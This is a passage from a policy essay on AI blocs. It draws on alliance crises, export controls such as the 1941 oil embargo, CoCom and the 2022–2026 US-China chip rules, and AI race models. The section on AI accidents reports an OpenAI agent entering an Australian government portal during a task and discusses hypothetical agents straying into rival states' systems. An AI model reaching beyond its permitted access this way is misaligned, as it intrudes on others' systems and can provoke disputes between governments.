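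During the Suez crisis of 1956, Eisenhower restrained Britain and France without withdrawing his promise to defend them. When the Soviet government hinted at rocket attacks on both countries on 5 November, American officials made it clear that such an attack would mean war with the United States. An alliance leader that can refuse to support a partner's war while still protecting the partner's homeland has an advantage over Germany in 1914, which had promised to support Austria-Hungary in whatever it chose to do.

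In the Suez crisis of 1956, the NATO treaty gave Washington no right to order Britain and France to withdraw, and its leverage came mostly from their need for American money and oil. That makes Suez a fairly close parallel to AI blocs, in which the leader's influence over its partners also depends on things they need to buy. But Eisenhower had his own reasons for wanting the war stopped. He feared that it would drive Arab governments towards Moscow, and it embarrassed him while he was condemning the Soviet invasion of Hungary. If Washington had wanted Nasser gone at that moment, it could have used the same financial power to pay for the invasion. Economic pressure on an adversary can also lead to war, as the American oil embargo on Japan helped to do in 1941.

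British ministers had expected the United States to tolerate the Suez operation once it had begun, so the alliance probably emboldened Britain before restraining it. French leaders concluded from Suez that they should depend less on the United States, which was one of several reasons why France built nuclear weapons and left NATO's joint command in 1966. As with Austria-Hungary after 1912, being restrained in one crisis changed what France wanted by the time of the next.

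### Cuba, 1962

The Soviet Union had no defence treaty in force with Cuba, but Khrushchev had loudly declared his support, especially after the United States backed a failed invasion by Cuban exiles in April 1961. In the summer of 1962, the two governments drafted a military agreement. Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader, wanted to publish it, but Khrushchev insisted on secrecy until Soviet nuclear missiles were in place. About 42,000 Soviet troops went to the island.

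An American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba on 14 October 1962. President John F. Kennedy announced a naval blockade on 22 October, and the members of the Organization of American States endorsed it the next day under the Rio Treaty. Kennedy also worried that an attack on Cuba might lead Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, to seize West Berlin, which the United States had promised to defend.

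Castro was ready to go further than Khrushchev. During the night of 26–27 October he wrote urging Khrushchev to launch a nuclear strike on the United States if it invaded Cuba. On 27 October a Soviet air-defence crew shot down an American plane without Moscow's approval. Khrushchev took these events as signs that he might lose control, and the next day he agreed to remove the missiles in return for Kennedy's promise not to invade. Kennedy's brother Robert had also told the Soviet ambassador, in confidence, that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey within months.

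Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union consulted its ally before settling the Cuban missile crisis. Khrushchev announced his decision to withdraw the missiles over the radio, partly because coded messages took hours to arrive. That delay led the two governments to set up a hotline in 1963. Castro was furious and refused to let UN inspectors into Cuba, but he couldn't prevent the settlement because Soviet soldiers controlled the missiles. The Kennedys did not tell the Turkish government that they had agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

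Khrushchev probably put missiles in Cuba both to defend it and to narrow the American lead in nuclear weapons. He said that he had acted to prevent another invasion, which was a reasonable fear. But he could have sent troops and conventional weapons instead, and signed the public treaty that Castro wanted. The United States had far more weapons that could hit the Soviet Union than the Soviets had that could hit the United States, and missiles in Cuba could reach Washington. The commitment to Cuba gave Khrushchev a place to put the missiles and a justification for doing so, but the imbalance in weapons best explains why he chose nuclear missiles of that range.

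A small member of an AI bloc could be in Castro's position, with the two leading powers trading away a facility on its territory. The bloc's leader could do this most easily if its own staff ran the facility. A partner that owned the chips and had its own engineers could refuse to switch the chips off.

### Four crises with known endings

These cases show that a patron can widen a crisis by giving up control over how a partner uses its support, and can limit one by keeping that control. They can't show which happens more often, because they were chosen for how they turned out. July 1914 is famous because it ended in a world war, and people study Suez as an alliance crisis because Washington stopped its allies.

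Crises that alliances prevented are mostly missing from the record. Suppose, for illustration, that alliances affect 100 quarrels, deterring 60 before anyone makes a threat, containing 30 after a crisis has begun, and widening 10. If historians write at length about all 10 of the widened crises but only 5 of the contained ones, the well-known cases will make it seem that alliances widen two-thirds of the quarrels they affect, when they actually widen one in ten.

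Mombauer points out that Europe's great powers avoided war with each other at several important moments before 1914, usually through conferences and mediation. Kronenbitter credits alliances with helping to calm three of those crises: the first Moroccan crisis, Russia's retreat over Bosnia in 1909, and the Balkan crisis of 1912–13. Counting crises from 1904 onward would make those alliances look much less dangerous than looking at July 1914 alone, though not harmless, since one failure led to a war that killed millions of people.

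The later crises also differ from 1914 in ways largely unrelated to alliance terms. Both superpowers had nuclear weapons, and each was so much stronger than its partners that it could usually withstand their anger. Either fact might explain the restraint as well as any treaty clause.

Comparisons between blocs and 1914 therefore deserve some suspicion. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Rethinking the “Lessons” of the First World War* (2018) warns that people often use history to support what they already believe. A contributor to a forum at H-Diplo/ISSF adds that, with scholars still disagreeing after a century, we can't say what the leaders of 1914 should have done to avoid the war. Comparing the same alliance in two crises, as with Germany and Austria-Hungary in 1912 and 1914, is more informative than comparing famous crises that led to disaster with famous ones that didn't. To find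 the crises that alliances prevented, historians would have to look for attacks that a government planned and then dropped because of its rival's allies, and few governments leave a clear record of why they decided not to attack.

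## Do technology export controls between blocs lead to retaliation and conflict?

Since 2022 the United States and China have repeatedly answered each other's technology controls with new ones. Several rounds hurt third countries, but neither government is publicly known to have threatened force over the controls. Earlier cases varied: Japan went to war with the United States less than five months after losing access to American oil in 1941, while the Soviet bloc lived with Western technology controls for more than four decades.

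### Why trade might keep alliances peaceful

Jackson and Nei (2014), in *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade*, model a world in which a country can attack only alone or together with its own allies. The target's other allies defend it. A country is vulnerable if some such coalition satisfies

strength of attackers > γ × strength of defenders,

where γ (gamma) measures the advantage of defence. If γ is 1.5, attackers need more than one and a half times the defenders' strength.

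A network of alliances is war-stable if no country is vulnerable, no two countries could make another vulnerable by forming a new alliance, and no country could safely drop an alliance it already has. The last condition reflects the assumption that maintaining an alliance takes resources, so a country would drop one it didn't need for its safety.

With three equally strong countries, A, B and C, and γ at 1.5, no network of alliances is stable, because any two countries have a combined strength of 2, which is enough to beat the third. If there are no alliances, A and B can gain by forming one and attacking C. If A and B are already allied, C is vulnerable to attack. If B is allied with both A and C, it can join either one against the other. If all three are allied, any two can turn on the third.

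Adding more countries doesn't help. Suppose a country needs an ally to avoid defeat by an aggressor. The ally could instead join the aggressor and share the spoils, so any alliance worth keeping for military reasons also gives the ally a chance to profit by changing sides. The only exception is a world with no alliances, in which even the weakest country could hold off the two strongest.

Trade changes this in two ways. It makes ties profitable, so countries keep more of them and have more potential defenders. An attacker also loses its trade with any partner it conquers. Suppose each tie between A, B and C is worth 4 to each partner, and conquering a country yields 6, which two attackers would split. Each attacker would gain 3 and lose 4, so neither attacks. One attacker alone would face two defenders and lose. The network of three allies is now stable.

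Now suppose B restricts exports to A, and the value of their tie falls to 2. B would profit from attacking A, but it needs C's help, and C would still lose 4. In this invented case, B's export controls alone leave the peace intact, but war becomes profitable for both B and C if C copies the controls and the value of its own tie with A also falls to 2.

Jackson and Nei show that two rival blocs can still be peaceful and stable in the model if members trade enough with one another and defenders have a large enough advantage. For two blocs of five equal countries each, a defensive advantage (γ) of five-thirds is sufficient.

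The evidence for the model is suggestive. The yearly rate of war per pair of countries was about 91% lower in 1960–2000 than in 1820–1959, and world exports rose from 7% of output in 1950 to 25% in 2012. Jackson and Nei acknowledge that incomes rose and democracy spread in the same period. They argue that nuclear weapons alone can't explain today's dense, stable alliances. In their regressions, neighbouring countries that trade more are less likely to be at war, but the link with the start of new wars is no longer statistically significant once they allow for repeated observations of the same pair. The model also concerns trade as a whole, and advanced chips are a small part of trade between the United States and China.

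### What governments expect trade to be

Countries in Jackson and Nei's model weigh war against the trade they have now. In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), the political scientist Dale Copeland argues that leaders care more about the trade they expect in future. According to an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on the book, he thinks trade can promote peace, as liberals argue, or dependence can lead to war, as realists argue, depending on these expectations. A state that expects trade to continue has a reason to keep the peace, while one that expects to lose vital supplies may prefer to act before it grows weaker.

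Suppose a country earns 10 a year from trade, looks ten years ahead, and would end up with 50 if it went to war. If it is sure that trade will last, peace is worth 100. If it sees a 70% chance of a permanent cut-off after the first year, peace is worth only 37 (10 for the first year plus 30% of the remaining 90), so war looks better even though the country's trade today is the same in both cases. War becomes the better choice once the chance of a cut-off passes about 56%.

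On this view, even a narrow export control can be dangerous if the target takes it as a sign that more will follow. But it is hard to establish what leaders expected. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, object that Copeland's account doesn't trace expectations to objective features of the international system, which limits its use in empirical work. A researcher who already knows that a war broke out can probably find a pessimistic memo from the months before it and count it as support for the theory.

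### Japan's oil and the Soviet bloc's technology

By 1940 Japan had been fighting in China for three years, and it bought roughly four-fifths of its oil from the United States. The United States restricted sales of aviation fuel in July 1940 and of scrap metal that autumn. After Japan began occupying southern Indochina in July 1941, President Roosevelt froze Japanese assets, and Britain and the Dutch authorities did the same. Roosevelt may not have intended to stop all oil sales, but American officials released none of the frozen money to pay for oil, so the freeze became a complete embargo.

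Japanese leaders thought their oil reserves would last about two years, and less in a major war. The oilfields of the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, could replace much of the oil Japan had lost, and the Dutch could do little to defend the colony because Germany had occupied the Netherlands. The United States wanted Japan to withdraw from China and Indochina before trade resumed, and Japan refused. On 7 December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, largely to stop the American fleet from interfering while Japanese forces seized Southeast Asia.

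This fits Copeland's argument well. Because Britain and the Dutch joined the embargo, Japan had no other large supplier, and it attacked their colonies as well as American bases. But the embargo was itself a response to Japanese expansion. Japan might have moved on Southeast Asia eventually even with American oil, so it is easier to argue that the embargo set the timing of the war than that it was the only cause.

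CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, started work in Paris around the end of 1949 and closed in 1994. Its members eventually included Japan, Australia and nearly all of NATO. It had no founding treaty, but members agreed on lists of arms, nuclear equipment and industrial goods with military uses, and any member could veto another's request to sell a listed item to a communist country. Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promises civilian nuclear technology to states that forgo nuclear weapons, CoCom offered its targets nothing in return. The Soviet Union responded with smuggling, industrial espionage and its own production.

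The controls also caused quarrels among the allies. In June 1982, the Reagan administration imposed sanctions, without its CoCom partners' agreement, to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment made under American licences. European governments told their companies to honour their contracts, and the administration dropped the sanctions in November.

| | Oil embargo on Japan, 1941 | CoCom, 1949–94 | US chip controls since 2022 |
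|---|---|---|---|
| What the target lost | Most of its oil | Listed technology | The most advanced chips and chipmaking machines |
| When it would run short | In about two years | No clear date | No clear date |
| Could it seize a substitute? | Yes | No | Very difficult |
| Price of lifting the controls | Withdrawal from China and Indochina | No specific demand | No specific demand |
| Nuclear weapons on both sides | No | Yes | Yes |

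The chip controls look more like CoCom on every point of comparison, but two precedents are too few to tell which difference mattered most. Nuclear weapons alone might explain why CoCom never led to war. If so, the form of the controls may have little effect on the risk of war between nuclear powers, though it could still affect smaller disputes.

Taiwan is the main reason to doubt the comparison with CoCom. It makes most of the world's advanced chips, and Beijing claims it. A conqueror probably couldn't run its chip factories for long without foreign machine parts, chemicals and software, so they would be worth much less to it than an oilfield. Jackson and Nei similarly expect an invader to gain less from an economy built on skills it can't easily extract. But controls could still weaken China's restraint, because the less it can buy from those factories, the less it loses if a war destroys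 them. The size of this effect is unclear, since China still buys many less advanced chips from Taiwan.

### Chips and minerals since 2022

The table follows the dispute from the first broad American controls to the latest Chinese decision.

| Date | Step | Other states affected | Beyond the economic domain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | US restricts sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China | Those whose companies use American technology | No |
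| July–September 2023 | Japan and the Netherlands restrict chipmaking equipment | Japan, Netherlands | No |
| August 2023 | China requires licences to export gallium and germanium | All buyers | No |
| December 2024 | US widens chip controls; China bans sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US | Resellers in third countries | No, though China also bars sales to the US military |
| April 2025 | China restricts seven rare earths after US tariffs | All buyers | No |
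| September–October 2025 | US extends its blacklist to subsidiaries; China broadens its rare-earth rules | Hosts of Chinese-owned firms; users of Chinese rare earths | No |
| October–November 2025 | The two sides agree a truce | Some relief for the same states | No |
| June 2026 | US bars foreign nationals from two Anthropic models | All, including allies | No |
| 16 November 2026 | US restricts Chinese use of data centres abroad | Five named countries, and data-centre hosts generally | No |
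| 24 November 2026 | China keeps its mineral ban suspended for two more months | None | No |

Washington needed Japan and the Netherlands to join its export controls on chipmaking machines because Chinese chipmakers could otherwise have bought the machines from Japanese and Dutch companies. Both governments wrote rules that didn't name China. Three days after the Dutch published their rules, Beijing announced that exports of gallium and germanium would require licences. The requirement applied to buyers in every country, so China could penalise the allies for joining the controls without singling them out.

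China took nearly nine months to answer the October 2022 controls with restrictions on minerals, but only one day to answer those of December 2024, probably because it had prepared the second response in advance. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) recounts that the April 2025 restrictions followed President Trump's global tariffs. By then China was using export controls in a dispute that had started over tariffs. Carmakers in Europe and Japan ran short of magnets as a result, though their governments had not imposed the tariffs.

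On 29 September 2025, the US extended its export blacklist to any company at least 50% owned by a blacklisted one. The rule could affect tens of thousands of companies, according to *Beijing’s anger at ‘extremely malicious’ US move to ramp up pressure* (Liu, 2025). The US Commerce Department said the rule closed "a significant loophole", while its Chinese counterpart promised "necessary measures". Ten days later, China announced export controls on more rare earths and on battery materials, and claimed authority over some foreign-made goods containing Chinese rare earths.

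The Dutch chipmaker Nexperia is an example of how such a rule can draw in an ally. Its Chinese owner was already on the American blacklist. On 30 September, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia's major decisions, citing poor governance and the risk of losing technology. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which left European carmakers short of simple chips. The Dutch minister denied acting on American instructions, but court documents showed that American officials had earlier called the company's Chinese chief executive an obstacle to an exemption. The Netherlands had its own reasons to act, so this is not a clear case of entrapment.

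Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October and agreed to ease some of their measures. China suspended its new October controls and, until 27 November 2026, its ban on mineral sales to the United States, according to TRT World's *China ends tech metal ban following Xi-Trump summit in Korea*. Washington suspended the subsidiary rule for a year. Exporters still needed Chinese licences for the minerals, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S*, so Beijing could still slow shipments without announcing a new ban.

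China's mineral controls helped push Washington to back down, according to *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80% of its natural graphite. Retaliation therefore widened the dispute and then helped contain it, because both sides were losing goods they couldn't quickly replace. This restraint may not last, because both governments now have a strong reason to find other suppliers, and a government that succeeds will have less to fear from the next round of controls.

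Neither side used force at any of these steps. China held large military exercises around Taiwan during these years, but cited Taiwanese politics and foreign support for the island as its reasons. The controls may have worsened relations enough to make such exercises more likely, but the sequence of events is not direct evidence of that.

### The order that cut off allies

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered the American AI company Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone in order to comply, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood that officials were worried about a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards against misuse for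 hacking, but it thought the risk was too small to justify a recall. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known US use of export controls on a specific frontier model.

The order made no exception for allies. A European Commission spokesperson said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", as The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reported. European leaders called for frontier models of their own, according to Semafor's *US’ Mythos restrictions heighten EU tech fears*. No European government is known to have retaliated. On 25 June, while Europeans still had no access, the Commission signed the Pax Silica Declaration.

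Washington relaxed the controls at the end of June. As part of the settlement, Anthropic agreed to give federal authorities its frontier models to test before release (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). European governments apparently received no guarantee against another cut-off.

Europe's weak position helps explain why the dispute stayed small. During the 1982 pipeline dispute, European governments could order companies on their own territory to keep supplying the equipment. In 2026 they could not give a similar order, because an American company controlled access to the models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute, quoted by The Decoder, suggested securing access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. If European governments took that advice, the next cut-off could lead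 to retaliation inside the American-led bloc.

### The November rule and China's answer

The rule of 16 November 2026 covers computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. A supplier needs an American licence if it knows its advanced chips are going to a data centre that will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is roughly the power of 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that even chips installed before the rule can require new permission if their use changes.

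The rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the Commerce Department considers likely routes for smuggling. About 40 countries already faced such a requirement, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Singapore had signed the San Francisco Declaration the day before, and Indonesia and Brazil are founders of WAICO, so the new list includes countries from both blocs. Shipments to companies with American headquarters are exempt if those companies file monthly reports, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

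Enforcement may be the most threatening part of the controls for third countries. According to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*, the Commerce Department will monitor governments that tolerate evasion and consider measures against them, including restrictions on their exports to the United States. A Malaysian data centre that rents chips to a Chinese company could lead to a trade dispute between Malaysia and the United States. If Malaysia forced the centre to drop its customer, China might retaliate against Malaysia instead.

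China's Foreign Ministry said the rule violated understandings between the two countries and promised "necessary measures". The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington went ahead. Three days after the rule came out, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Xi said that disagreements they couldn't resolve immediately "should be managed constructively to prevent conflicts from escalating" (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The dispute over chips didn't prevent an understanding on military AI, at least that week.

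On 24 November, three days before its suspension of the mineral ban was due to expire, China extended the suspension until 27 January 2027. The separate ban on sales to American military users stayed in force, according to ABC Color's *China suspende hasta enero los controles a la exportación de minerales estratégicos* (2026). As of late November, China's only known responses to the data-centre rule were protests and threats.

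China may still retaliate. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, told VOA that the new date roughly matches the end of the tariff truce on 10 January. On 25 November, Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on China over excess manufacturing capacity, and China again reserved the right to respond. If the data-centre rule took effect on 19 November as scheduled, existing data centres have until 17 February to get licences, about three weeks after China must decide whether to restore its mineral ban.

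Short extensions give both governments repeated chances to bargain, but they also keep companies and officials expecting a cut-off. Copeland argues that this expectation is dangerous if the goods are vital and hard to replace. But China may be growing less dependent on American chips. Bessent said it had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips it can buy under licence, because it was building its own supply. Greater self-sufficiency would give Beijing less reason to fight for access, but China would also lose less trade in a war, which removes a reason for peace in Jackson and Nei's model.

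## Could an AI accident become a dispute between blocs?

Governments escalated the chip dispute deliberately. An AI system could also start a dispute that nobody wanted, for instance by entering another country's computers while trying to finish a task. Such an intrusion has already happened between two allies, the United States and Australia, without causing a serious quarrel. The same accident would probably be harder to explain between rival blocs. Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for such cases, but they have not said publicly what counts as an incident.

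Accidents are a reason to prefer a single regime only if it would have fewer of them or would settle the resulting disputes more easily. People who believe this usually argue that rival blocs cut corners on safety, and that separate rules leave them without an agreed account of what went wrong. A good communication channel between the blocs could help with the second problem but would do little about the first.

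### Cutting corners to win

The best-known model of corner-cutting comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions take time, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the other teams' precautions.

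A team scores 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever wins. Here e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams with capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, both know this, and the enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the chance of disaster is 40%. The follower could overtake only by choosing a level below 0.3, which would give it an expected score of slightly less than 0.3. Letting the leader win gives it exactly 0.3 (a 60% chance of scoring 0.5), so it stays behind. If the leader took any more precautions, the follower would gain by cutting its own and winning. The most safety the leader can afford is therefore

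s = (c₁ − c₂) / e,

up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity, the same leader can afford only 0.3, and the chance of disaster rises to 70%. If its lead then shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1, the chance rises to 90%.

Export controls could raise or lower the leader's safety level, since they may widen its lead but also increase enmity. If they raised the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 and the enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety level would fall from 0.6 to 0.5. Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, seems to believe that a lead lets a country be more cautious. In May 2026 he said that he did not think the US and China would be discussing AI if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

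Real teams may not know how capable they or their rivals are. The table applies the model to two teams whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.5 | Chance of disaster, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own capability | 56% | 67% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information makes the race more dangerous. In the table, teams take the most care when they don't know anyone's capabilities, including their own, because a team that doesn't know it is weak has less reason to take risks. But if teams already know their own capabilities, learning their rivals' capabilities makes no difference at full enmity and lowers the risk at moderate enmity. With a wider range of capabilities, it can also raise the risk. Inspections under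 a single regime would mostly give members information about their rivals, so the model isn't clear evidence against inspections.

Merging national efforts into blocs reduces the number of racers but may make them more hostile. If five countries race separately, know only their own capabilities, and have an enmity of 0.2, the chance of disaster is 54%. If they merge into two blocs and the enmity stays at 0.2, the chance falls to 44%. But if the merger raises the enmity above about 0.44, the race becomes more dangerous than before, and at full enmity the chance is 67%.

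In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a single regime that ran one joint project would face no risk, because the model assumes that precautions only slow a project down. A single regime could instead leave many companies racing under common rules, and it would then be safer only if the companies obeyed them.

Later models give less uniform results. *To Regulate or Not* (2020), by The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira and colleagues, models many developers who choose between safe and unsafe development and imitate those who do well. When the race can be won soon, developers who ignore safety tend to win at society's expense. But this conflict between private and public interest arises only under some conditions, and in some long races society would do better if developers took more risks. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, by Travis LaCroix and Aydin Mohseni, contains an argument for blocs, because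 its model finds that cooperation on safe development is more likely when groups are small, cooperating requires little sacrifice, and members think failure is a serious danger.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play governments and AI companies. The facilitators reported that races were destabilising and that cooperation mattered a great deal for avoiding catastrophe. Players reached international agreements but had trouble making them robust.

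Games like this are good for finding moves that planners have overlooked, but they can't measure how much blocs raise the risk of an accident. The designers decide how dangerous haste is, so if hurried teams do badly, that may only reflect the rules. The facilitators also didn't run matched sets of games, one with rival blocs and the other with a single regime. The race models end at the disaster and don't include a stage where one country accuses another of an attack.

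Rivalry between companies may matter more than rivalry between governments. An American AI company's closest competitors are mostly other American companies. An agreement between the United States and China would ease the competitive pressure on that company only if it also restrained those competitors, as proposed joint slowdowns are meant to do.

The space race offers a rough historical comparison. In 1967, a fire during a ground test killed three American astronauts, and the crash of Soyuz 1 killed a Soviet cosmonaut. Historians often attribute both accidents partly to schedule pressure. Neither became a dispute between the superpowers, because each had lost its own people on its own territory. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on computers by itself, can make a mistake in another country while its operators are in their own.

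### The Australian portal

In June 2026 an agent run by the American company OpenAI reached an Australian government portal. The government learned of it only in September. Disclosure and a parliamentary hearing settled the matter.

The two governments didn't need an AI bloc to do this. Both had signed the Pax Silica Declaration, but it deals with supply chains and played no known part. Australian officials probably had little reason to suspect that Washington was using a company's agent to attack them, because the two countries are treaty allies and share intelligence. The delay of about three months was embarrassing, but it didn't look like preparation for something worse.

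If the agent had instead reached a Chinese ministry's portal, Beijing might have noticed traffic from an American data centre in June, heard nothing all summer, and concluded that someone was hiding an intelligence operation. OpenAI could hardly have sent its engineers to testify in Beijing, and American officials might have stopped it from handing over records showing how its model worked.

The reverse case would be difficult too. If a Chinese company's agent entered an Australian portal, the company might not be free to send the evidence to Australian authorities. China's 2021 Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement without official approval.

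These two cases are hypothetical, and the real one is a single incident that became known. If companies or governments have hidden similar accidents from a rival, the comparison can't include them.

### Rival tests and reporting rules

Safety tests affect how a government judges whether an intrusion was deliberate. Suppose a foreign company runs an agent 10,000 times a month, and the government puts the chance of a deliberate attack through that agent at 1% in any month. If tests suggest that the agent strays into outside systems once in 10,000 runs, the chance of at least one such accident in a month is about 63%. When an intrusion occurs, the government should put the chance that it was deliberate at only about 2%.

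If tests instead suggest that the agent strays once in a million runs, the chance of an accident in that month is only about 1%, so an attack and an accident look equally likely. A company that has convinced everyone its agent is safe may therefore find it harder to persuade them that a real accident wasn't an attack.

Under separate standards, each bloc may have its own estimate of how often the agent fails. Testers can get different failure rates from the same system by giving it different tasks, more tools or more attempts. Washington could cite tests in which the agent often strayed, and Beijing could cite tests in which it almost never did, without either lying. Common test methods would narrow the argument about how likely an accident was, though they wouldn't reveal what happened in the incident itself.

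Reporting rules also differ. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to a state office, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Chinese rules that took effect in November 2025 give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a serious cybersecurity incident. The California law mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, while the Chinese rules cover harm to networks and data, so an intrusion that hurt nobody might count only under the Chinese rules. Neither set of rules requires a company to warn the foreign government affected.

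The United States and China do not yet seem to agree on basic AI terms. Before the first talks under the Trump administration, the consultant Paul Triolo expected officials to try to settle some of them, such as what defines a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Each side also wants to set rules for others. The Daily Signal reported that Bessent talked in May of putting American best practices and values into AI and then rolling them out "to the world". WAICO plans to harmonise technical standards among its own members.

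Standards are not completely separate, however, because both countries take part in the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies. The committee's standards mostly cover terminology, management and engineering practice, so they give investigators some common ground but don't oblige a government to share evidence after an accident.

An agreed account of an accident helps, but two governments can settle the dispute without one. On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided off Hainan, an island in southern China. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island. Each government blamed the other's pilot, and they never agreed on who had caused the collision. China released the crew after 11 days, when Washington sent a letter saying it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the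 plane's landing without permission. Beijing presented this as an apology, though Washington said it wasn't one.

Common rules may also fail to produce an agreed account of an accident. On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. The Soviet Union belonged to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN body that sets rules for investigating air accidents, but when its divers recovered the flight recorders, Moscow kept them secret. Soviet leaders claimed for years that the plane was spying. ICAO could not confirm that the crew had made a navigation error until 1993, after Russia had handed over the recordings. A single AI regime would need more than a rule that members share their records, because the member holding the evidence would also have the most reason to hide it.

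### What Washington and Beijing agreed

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but they appear to have wanted different things. The United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign-policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes Beijing as using the dialogue partly to steady the whole relationship, and Washington as treating it as a specialised channel for managing risk.

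Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* recounts that the Geneva channel did not continue after the American administration changed. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had then gone more than two years without official talks.

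Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start again, and in September they announced a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, refers to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and to a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026), has almost the same two sentences but uses "super intelligence" instead of AI and puts the next exchange "by" November.

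The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to use the new term, "super intelligence". Beijing replied that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, but it continued to write "artificial intelligence" in its own text. The difference won't matter much if each government files incidents under its own term, but if American officials reserved "super intelligence" for the most powerful systems, they might decide that the channel doesn't cover an accident with an ordinary agent.

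The two governments differ more over what the dialogue is for. Xi told Trump that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the leaders' agreements included jointly preventing the misuse and abuse of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). The American fact sheet, as quoted by The Korea Times, commits the dialogue only to an exchange of views.

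Neither government has publicly explained which accidents the channel would cover. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what each would tell the other. Before the summit, American negotiators proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan. A case like the Australian one might not qualify, since an agent can enter a government portal without threatening anybody's security. But the victim might not know that at first, which is when an explanation would be most useful.

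Bessent gave slightly more detail on American plans in a November speech, reported in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents, and that he expected the two to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. (Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but it quotes the speech directly.) Sharing test methods would address part of the problem of rival standards. If Beijing already knew how often an American agent strayed in tests, it would have some reason to believe a later message that an intrusion was an accident.

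### The understanding on military decisions

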